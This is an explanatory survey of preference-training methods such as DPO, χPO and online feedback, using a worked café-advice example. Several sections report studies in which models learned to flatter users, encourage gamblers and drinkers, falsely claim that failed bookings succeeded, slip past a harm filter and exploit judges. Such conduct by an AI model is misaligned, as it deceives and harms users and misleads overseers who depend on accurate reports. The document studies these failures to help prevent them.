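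Their method, χPO, makes a small change to DPO's loss:

loss = −log σ(β φ(*u*₊) − β φ(*u*₋)), with φ(*u*) = *u* + log *u*

Here *u*₊ is the preferred answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and *u*₋ is the same ratio for the other answer. In DPO, φ(*u*) is log *u*, so representing a large difference in reward requires making one answer exponentially more likely relative to the other. With the added *u*, a much smaller change represents the same difference. An answer's probability can then grow by a factor of at most about 1 + *R*/β, or 21 in the example above. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. The full method also clips the difference between the two terms to a fixed range.

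The table compares a KL penalty with χPO's combined penalty, using the judge that scores D at 0.95:

| β | Share of D, KL only | True quality, KL only | Share of D, combined | True quality, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.10 | 25% | 0.55 |

At β = 0.1, the combined penalty is more conservative than KL alone and gives a slightly worse policy. But with the combined penalty, the developer can lower β until the policy gives B almost every time, before D becomes a problem. With KL alone, no value of β does better than about 0.64. D still gains a large share under the combined penalty if β is too low, so the developer still has to choose β, but the range of good values is much wider.

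### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

*V* exp(2*R*) √(*C* log(|Π|/δ) / *n*)

where *C* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, *n* the number of preference pairs, |Π| the number of policies the network can represent, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and *V* a limit on the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities. The guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest *C* of any policy the network can represent. In the café example, that would be 1,000 instead of B's 3.3, so a developer would need about 300 times as many pairs to guarantee the same shortfall from always giving B.

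The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reference policy wrote both answers in every pair.
- Each answer has a fixed reward that determines people's preferences, as DPO also assumes.
- The network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a known range.

The best β also depends on the comparison policy's coverage, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find that value from the data. A default β gives a weaker guarantee, with *C* in place of √*C*.

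The assumption of fixed rewards may fail for fiction. Suppose three readers rank stories X, Y and Z as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no set of fixed rewards can reproduce that cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences like these, good coverage of the best policy isn't enough for any algorithm to guarantee a good result, however many preference pairs it has.

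The formula is also useless for calculating how many comparisons a real model needs. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 11 billion, far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset. But the formula does show why covering good answers should matter more than covering every answer. χPO's guarantee applies to the reward that explains people's choices, so if people prefer flattery, the guarantee is about how well the model flatters them.

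### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
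| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Poor settings harmed χPO less than they harmed DPO in this experiment, which is particularly useful when a developer has no reliable judge for choosing the settings. χPO still got worse with four passes at β = 0.05. The two methods' best results are almost equal, so the experiment doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO. The results are averages of three runs, and a short summary is easier to judge than a short story.

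χPO's guarantee also assumes that the reference policy produced the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this is often false. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback came from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities the developer of a smaller model can't obtain.

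Their alternative, PEPO, divides the log into parts and trains a policy on each with a modified version of DPO. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after an adjustment that makes the policies comparable, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6, 0.099 and 0.001. Ignoring the adjustment, the lowest values are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.001. After rescaling, B has 67% and D only 0.2%.

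PEPO can draw from the combined policy by sampling an answer from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. Sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

The guarantee applies only to a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and answers, so it doesn't cover how a neural network generalises to unfamiliar text. Combining the policies, like averaging several judges' scores, also doesn't remove shared biases.

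*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also reports that its method, SquaredPO, which uses a different penalty, was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts. These results make it plausible that offline training can keep a policy near its data, but only if the method constrains the policy strongly enough.

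### Fixed ratings and new ideas

Fixed data is also easier to judge carefully. In online training, the judge has to score new answers quickly and usually without human help. With a fixed log, several people can spend weeks reading the same answers, discussing them and correcting one another before training starts, and the answers don't change in response to their mistakes.

This makes the ratings easier to get right, but a policy that maximises them can still move outside the data to get an even higher rating. Imitating every reply that passes a threshold is more cautious. If the café judge scores D at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.6, B and D both pass. Imitation then raises D's share only from 0.1% to 0.3%, because it multiplies the probability of every passing reply by 3.3. If the judge instead overrates C, imitation gives B about 75% of the time and C about 25%, for an average quality of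 0.63. A policy that maximised the same scores would always give C.

The main objection to staying close to the data is that some valuable work has to be unlike anything in the log. A developer who wants a model to invent a new kind of business can't collect examples of that business in advance. Records of past founders would help, but nobody has a complete record of how a founder thought, and imitating old plans may not produce a new kind of business.

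Familiar methods can solve some new problems. An old chess program would probably play well under slightly different rules if a programmer edited the rules for two pieces, because its method of searching ahead would still work. The program can safely explore positions that nobody has played because the rules of chess determine who won, but no such rules determine whether a business plan is good.

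A developer could instead expand the log gradually. A model might first assist founders, who would try some of its suggestions and record the results. People would assess each new set of records before the next model trained on it. This would preserve some of the safety of fixed ratings, but it would be slow, and training would no longer use a single fixed log.

The disagreement is partly about whether the rare answers a policy is missing are mostly excellent or mostly overrated. At β = 0.02, the combined penalty gives D a share of 1.4% whether D deserves its score of 0.95 or the score is a mistake. A rule based only on scores and coverage gives the same result in both cases, so someone has to assess more answers like D to tell them apart.

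### When developers loosen the constraint

Some researchers think existing offline methods stay too close to their data. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained a model to write replies to hotel reviews. They describe DPO's KL constraint as overly conservative because it keeps the policy close to mediocre replies in the log. They replace it with a looser constraint based on an estimate of how densely the data cover each kind of reply. The policy can then change the proportions of different replies freely, as long as it stays where there are data.

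This complaint is compatible with Huang and colleagues' view that KL is too weak. With a perfect judge and β = 0.1, a KL penalty would still make the café policy give A about a fifth of the time, although the log contains 300 examples of the better reply B. With a faulty judge and a smaller β, the same penalty lets the policy give mostly D. A constraint on which replies are allowed could exclude D and still let the policy always give B. But it would depend on the density estimate, and the policy could exploit any rare reply that the estimate wrongly counted as familiar.

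Wang and Ge report a 17.0% improvement over the best competing method on an automatic measure and a 71.8% win rate in people's overall assessments. These figures are for the complete method, which also supplies missing facts about the hotel and guest and orders the training pairs from easy to difficult. So they don't show how much the looser constraint contributed.

The hotel log contained only one reply to each review, so Wang and Ge treated the managers' replies as the preferred answers and used GPT-4 to construct worse ones. Guests never compared the two kinds of reply. If some managers' replies were defensive or insincere, the policy could stay within the data and still learn to imitate them.

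## When the error is already in the log

The case for staying close to the data depends on the labels in the log being roughly right. Suppose people rate most replies correctly but rate the flattering reply C at 0.9, when its true quality is 0.4, because they enjoy hearing that their café plan is brilliant. At β = 0.05, the exponential target gives C a weight of 0.099 × exp(18), or about 6.5 million, compared with about 361,000 for B. C gets 95% of the probability, and average true quality falls from 0.55 in the log to 0.42.

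Caution about rare answers doesn't help, because C isn't rare. It has 99 ratings averaging 0.9, which put its lower confidence bound at 0.78, well above B's 0.63, so the pessimistic rule also chooses C. χPO's combined penalty slows the shift toward C but doesn't reverse it. At β = 0.05, C gets a probability of 45% and average quality stays at 0.55. At β = 0.02, C gets 80% and quality falls to 0.46. With a KL penalty alone, no value of β raises quality noticeably above the log's 0.55.

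### Three sources of wrong labels

People sometimes reward what pleases them. The person with the café plan may know that reply C contains no advice and still click thumbs-up because it was nice to read. A friend reading the same reply would probably rate it lower.

In other cases, people can't see the fault. A patient who receives a clear, friendly answer that overlooks a drug interaction has no reason to give it a low rating. Asking the patient to rate more carefully wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't mention the interaction.

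The feedback may also measure something other than quality, such as sales or engagement. The records can be accurate, but the developer is wrong to treat them as ratings of quality. Chai Research, a chatbot company, has published work on training its models for engagement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms that optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They think the training could have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

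### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy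 in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

That comparison was a weak check on this error. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on thumbs ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial that counts the same ratings shows an improvement.

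OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and test for sycophancy before release
- let some volunteers try new versions early
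- improve its evaluations and user trials, and tell users more about each update.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

In its posts, OpenAI describes online training, in which the model writes new answers as it trains. (Its "offline evaluations" are tests on fixed datasets before release.) OpenAI may have used logged thumbs ratings to train a reward model that scored those answers, but it doesn't explain how the ratings became a reward. It didn't publish a version trained with only the thumbs signal added, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings. The case is good evidence that errors in user feedback can get past a large company's checks, but it doesn't show whether an offline method would have done better or worse.

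### Training on the feedback of easily influenced users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of such feedback under controlled conditions, with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
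2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. One pass of KTO on those examples produces the next model.

Each round trains on a finished log, but the latest model wrote that log, so the whole process is closer to online training.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, simulated users discussed problems such as drinking or gambling with a therapy chatbot and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the behaviour. In one example, it praises a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets and advises her on keeping the stock records straight.

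In the booking task, the model tried to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk people out of the trip. In the other two tasks, it left out the risks of harmful actions that people were considering, and agreed with their political opinions, however extreme.

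The most worrying result is how few misleading ratings were needed. In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues reduced to 2% the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give those users harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the notes it received described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to tell them apart when the only difference was whether they liked red or blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished them, it used their replies, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable group and 20% with the others.

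Selecting only the extremes probably helps a small group have such a large effect. If 2% of the conversations in a pool come from vulnerable users, and all of those rank in the top sixteenth, they make up 32% of the approved examples. Real thumbs ratings involve a similar selection because users rate few messages, so a small group that often rates messages positively can supply much of the approved part of a log.

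### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Training without safety data often barely changed the scores, and in the version with 2% vulnerable users they were the same as before training.

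The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the log before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every case.

Filtering failed for two reasons. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, the filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. The filter missed this even though it received the tool's error messages and instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

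Ratings from people outside the conversation are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### How far the simulated results generalise

Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four tasks and used GRPO instead of KTO to train 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided answers, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. A separate model scored the harm, and it agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

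The targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the task:

| Task | Rank correlation between model size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| Advice from a general chatbot | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

The first two tasks are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice task step by step to find out why their results differ. Once they presented the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Larger models were safer than smaller ones, as in the therapy task, only when users' vulnerability was also stated explicitly and no longer showed in their writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for care, but also to be better at detecting from users' tone that they want approval.

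Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that online training offers some protection that offline training lacks. A model with good safety training rarely writes harmful answers, so GRPO rarely rewards one. A log, however, can contain any number of harmful answers that somebody else wrote and users approved. The argument is plausible, but all their experiments used GRPO, so they didn't test the comparison.

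These users were all simulated, and their ratings depended heavily on the model playing them. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the same replies, only 12% of its ratings were within one point of the originals. Some details were also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The experiments therefore show what training can do with this kind of feedback, but not how common such feedback is in real logs.

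Sycophancy may escalate more in real conversations than in simulated ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people and models made each other more sycophantic as a conversation went on, whereas when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next turn. A study with simulated users could therefore miss the escalation.

### The judge that never saw the story

Williams and colleagues cited a study with real people in support of their findings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate. The tasks were programming and answering a question about a long story, where the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

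Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Carroll, later examined the code. Their post on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious faults. In the reading task, the judge received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

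The policy received only the beginning of the story. According to GPT-4o, the shortened text did not contain enough information to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and Fluri repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the judge and the policy the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

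Another run kept the newer model and the written reasoning but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the judge's score rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or on something else that was different in the original run.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since human raters often can't read a long source either. The ICLR Blogposts article objects that the original paper never mentions the restrictions. It also points out that judges without the story had other ways to check an argument in the earlier research that inspired the design.

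Chandna and Fluri didn't repeat the study with people, so they haven't refuted the original result that people found the trained model's wrong answers more convincing. They also re-ran only one of the two versions of the reading task. In the programming task, about a third of the problems were cut short and the model had little room for its programs, but nobody has measured how much this affected the results.

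The study no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on human feedback, with a properly informed judge, teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about judges that lack essential information. Many users who rate medical or legal answers also lack essential information, so the result is still relevant to logs of their ratings. But it can't show how often such training misleads people in practice, and it gives Williams and colleagues less support than they had hoped.

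### When the model writes the next log

Companies can train a model on user feedback, deploy it, and collect the next log from its conversations. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the simulated-user experiments, Carroll calls this "iterated training and deployment" and says many companies already have large amounts of thumbs-up data.

Even cautious training can go badly wrong after enough rounds. Suppose that each round trains towards the exponential target, with the latest log as its starting point, and that users keep rating C at 0.9. After *k* rounds, the policy is

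π_k(*y*) ∝ π0(*y*) exp(*k* *r*(*y*)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05:

| Rounds | Share of B | Share of C | Average user rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 35% | 17% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 38% | 28% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 27% | 66% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 0.89 | 0.42 |

The KL divergence from the original log is only 0.04 after the first round but about 2.0 after ten. Users' ratings rise every round, so a developer who compared each version with the one before would see a series of small improvements.

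Keeping the first model as the reference policy in every round would prevent this accumulation, if training also corrects for the changed proportions of replies in each new log. The policy would then stay as it was after the first round, so it couldn't improve much in later rounds even if the ratings were right.

The loop also changes what the log contains. By the tenth round, a thousand new entries would include about 52 copies of B and two of A, so the developer would learn much less about the alternatives to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who disliked ChatGPT's flattery and moved to other services when they couldn't stop it. The study doesn't establish how common this is, but if such users leave, a larger share of the ratings in the next log will also come from people who like flattery.

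### Remedies

A developer can pay experts to rate the answers again. If they rate every C entry at 0.4, the exponential target gives B 96%, as it would have with correct ratings from the start. This works even after ten rounds of the loop, because 52 copies of B are enough for training to recover it.

Partial relabelling can be ineffective. If experts correct only half of the C entries, the other half keep their ratings of 0.9, and training on the individual ratings still gives C 90%. It would be better to use the experts' ratings to estimate the error in all similar entries. If users overrate flattering replies by 0.5 on average in the sample experts check, the developer can subtract 0.5 from the ratings of the other flattering replies. Experts' time is also best spent on the highest-rated answers, since those have the most influence on training.

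Experts can help when people reward what pleases them, and when the fault is visible to someone with more knowledge. They can't help if the log doesn't contain the necessary information, such as the booking tool's error message. The failed filters in the simulated experiments suggest that experts might also miss subtle steering, although those filters were language models, and a human expert with time to read might do better. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o but couldn't say exactly what.

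Waiting for a later outcome helps when an answer is pleasant to read but leads to trouble. The café's accounts a year after the conversation are better evidence of the advice's quality than the owner's first reaction. Long-term satisfaction, the measure OpenAI promised, is weaker evidence than the accounts because people can remain satisfied with bad advice, especially if they never find out what better advice would have been.

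Rewarding later outcomes could also give a model more opportunity to influence people before those outcomes are measured. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. In their exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm over runs of one or two turns.

The simplest remedy is to discard the suspect signal. If the café developer ignores all the ratings and imitates the original log, average quality stays at 0.55, compared with 0.42 if the developer trusts the ratings. But the developer also loses the correct information that B is better than A.

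Discarding the thumbs-up ratings and training only on the thumbs-down ones would still discourage the model from admitting that a booking had failed, even though OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The simulated users in the booking task gave low ratings to honest reports of an error.

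## What is lost without fresh samples

Relabelling can correct the ratings in a log, but it can't add new answers. If the policy keeps writing answers during training and a good judge scores them, the scores reveal current mistakes that a fixed log can't show, including ones that training has just introduced. Some of the new answers may also be better than anything in the log.

Suppose the café policy has learned to favour reply B and occasionally extends it by working out how many coffees a day would cover the rent. This extended reply, E, has a true quality of 0.9. E is not in the log, so offline training can make it more likely only indirectly, because it resembles B. If the policy writes E once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight new answers contains it about 8% of the time. When it does, a reliable judge scores E above the rest of the group, and the update makes E more likely.

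Fresh samples help only with answers that the policy already gives occasionally. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, new answers expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons miss, but what the model produces still limits the training. If the policy wrote a particular answer once in a million attempts, a log containing an expert's version of that answer would be far more useful than new samples.

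### How each batch improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why a policy can learn more from repeated fresh batches than from one large log. As the policy improves, its coverage of good answers improves too. Suppose one kind of good answer makes up one in a thousand of the first batch. The policy learns little about it at first, but once an update has raised its share to 10%, the next thousand answers contain about a hundred examples.

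They compare the number of labelled pairs needed to bring a policy's parameters within a distance ε of the best policy's. Ignoring constants and most logarithms, the requirements are

offline: at least *C*/ε²

online: the larger of *R*²/ε² and *C* log(*R*/ε)

where *C* measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, and *R* limits how far apart their parameters can be. With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 online. The omitted constants make these numbers useless as forecasts, but they show how large the difference can be.

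The offline figure is a worst case for logs that the starting policy generated, so fewer pairs could be enough if better writers produced the log. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of answers the developer chose to be as informative as possible. Both results are for a simplified class of policies and assume the labels follow people's true preferences. With a biased judge, online training converges to the judge's preferences instead.

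### Meta's comparison

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of fresh answers by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the answers with Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model. For mathematics, they used problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one.

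The DPO runs differ in how often the researchers updated the model that writes the answers. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates on open-ended requests, and the Math500 figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
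| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

(The paper's main table places the GPT-4o figures under another benchmark's heading, but a second table repeats two of them as AlpacaEval results.)

Offline DPO achieved 46% of online DPO's gain with GPT-4 as the judge, 24% with GPT-4o as the judge, and 56% on Math500. Periodically refreshing the samples achieved nearly all of online DPO's gain. On Math500, the refreshed and online methods scored within two points of each other, which is about the measurement error. Refreshing less often also lets a developer generate many answers in parallel. On open-ended requests, however, training with a refresh every 100 updates was too unstable to use.

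Athene-RM-8B also ranked the answers in the offline run on open-ended requests, so the comparison shows the value of fresher answers under the same judge. It doesn't show how training on a log of real users' feedback would compare with online training.

The mathematics results are the stronger evidence because a program checked the answers. Language models graded the open-ended answers, and the policy had learned to exploit Athene-RM-8B's preference for long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, but these adjustments don't remove other biases that the reward model and the graders share.

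Online training on open-ended requests alone also reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, even as the AlpacaEval score rose. Training on both kinds of task gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues ran this test only with online DPO, so we don't know whether offline training would have lowered the Math500 score less.

### When logged answers work better

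The advantage of fresh answers depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on each model's own new answers or on other models' answers from UltraFeedback. The same judge, PairRM, labelled both sets. These are the changes in AlpacaEval win rate after one round:

| Model | Win rate before training | Change with its own answers | Change with UltraFeedback answers |
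|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Zephyr's answers were much weaker than Llama's at the start, so UltraFeedback probably contained many answers better than Zephyr could write. After one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues suggest that models first need varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later need high-quality ones.

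Another model's answers don't always help, though. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points from answers by a smaller model, aya-3B, and did much better with its own. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, regardless of their quality, but Zephyr's results show that this doesn't hold in general.

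### Why offline and online training should match

In most online training, the reward model that scores the new answers has learned people's preferences from a log. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training should then help at all, since an offline method could learn from the same log directly. Passing the log through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't create any.

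Under ideal assumptions, the two methods give the same result. Suppose reply B starts out three times as likely as reply C, people choose B over C 90% of the time, and β is 1. A reward model fits these choices best if B's reward is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than C's. The exponential target then multiplies the starting ratio by nine, making B about 27 times as likely as C. DPO's loss is lowest at the same ratio. In both methods, these comparisons leave the probability of reply D undetermined.

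Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods generally have the same set of best solutions. The proof requires that the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions, that the policy network can represent the best solutions, and that training finds them exactly.

In practice, the results differed. The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For the runs it calls online, the researchers sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst with DPO's loss. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as offline DPO. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat human-written summaries:

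| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the starting model's answers, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the offline DPO model's answers, ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Lanchantin and colleagues would call the method in the third row offline, since the model that writes the answers is never newer than the starting model. Yet this method achieves two-thirds of the smaller model's improvement over offline DPO and all of the larger model's. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a reward model rank the policy's own answers, which didn't require samples from a newer model.

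### Is the reward easier to learn?

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training wasn't enough to close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run made almost no difference. The gap also remained when the training comparisons came from a narrower set of answers.

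Coverage is an older explanation, associated with *The Importance of Online Data*. An offline method can control the policy's distance from the reference only on the kinds of answers in its log. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the full explanation, partly because their online and offline runs used the same penalty. That argument is weak because the penalty in DPO's loss acts only on the answers in the training pairs, which in the online runs were the policy's own.

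Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the rule for recognising a good summary is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, whereas offline DPO must search among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

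The explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that producing one took little more than recognising a good one. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Checking a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can simply copy it. The score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after the online round.

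Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a log covers them better. A reward model can't learn to match references it has never seen, so the ROUGE-L result may show only that fresh answers are useless when the reward model is inaccurate.

The explanation gives little reason to expect online training with a reward model to help much on tasks that are hard to judge. For example, if recognising a funny joke is as hard as writing one, ranking new jokes with a reward model adds little.

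### Correcting the judge as the policy changes

Fresh answers do add new information when someone with better judgement assesses them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on two tasks:

- Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment.

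In each task, the judge and the policy started as the same model. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans, served as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the maximum possible and reported other results as a percentage of them.

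Training against the uncorrected judge recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these figures are the best results before over-optimisation set in, which happened within a few hundred updates. The researchers found them by having the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 updates.

They then corrected the judge during training. One version changed only the judge's instructions:

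1. The policy trains against the judge for 50 updates.
2. The expert scores about 100 new answers to check whether quality has fallen.
3. If quality has not fallen significantly, training continues.
4. If it has, training stops and the expert critiques new answers.
5. The researchers use the critiques to rewrite the judge's instructions, keep the versions that agree best with the expert, and resume training.

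In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned the judges to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These judges were harder to exploit, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for quality to fall.

| Judge | Stories: share of gain recovered | Plans: share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
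| Fine-tuned | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

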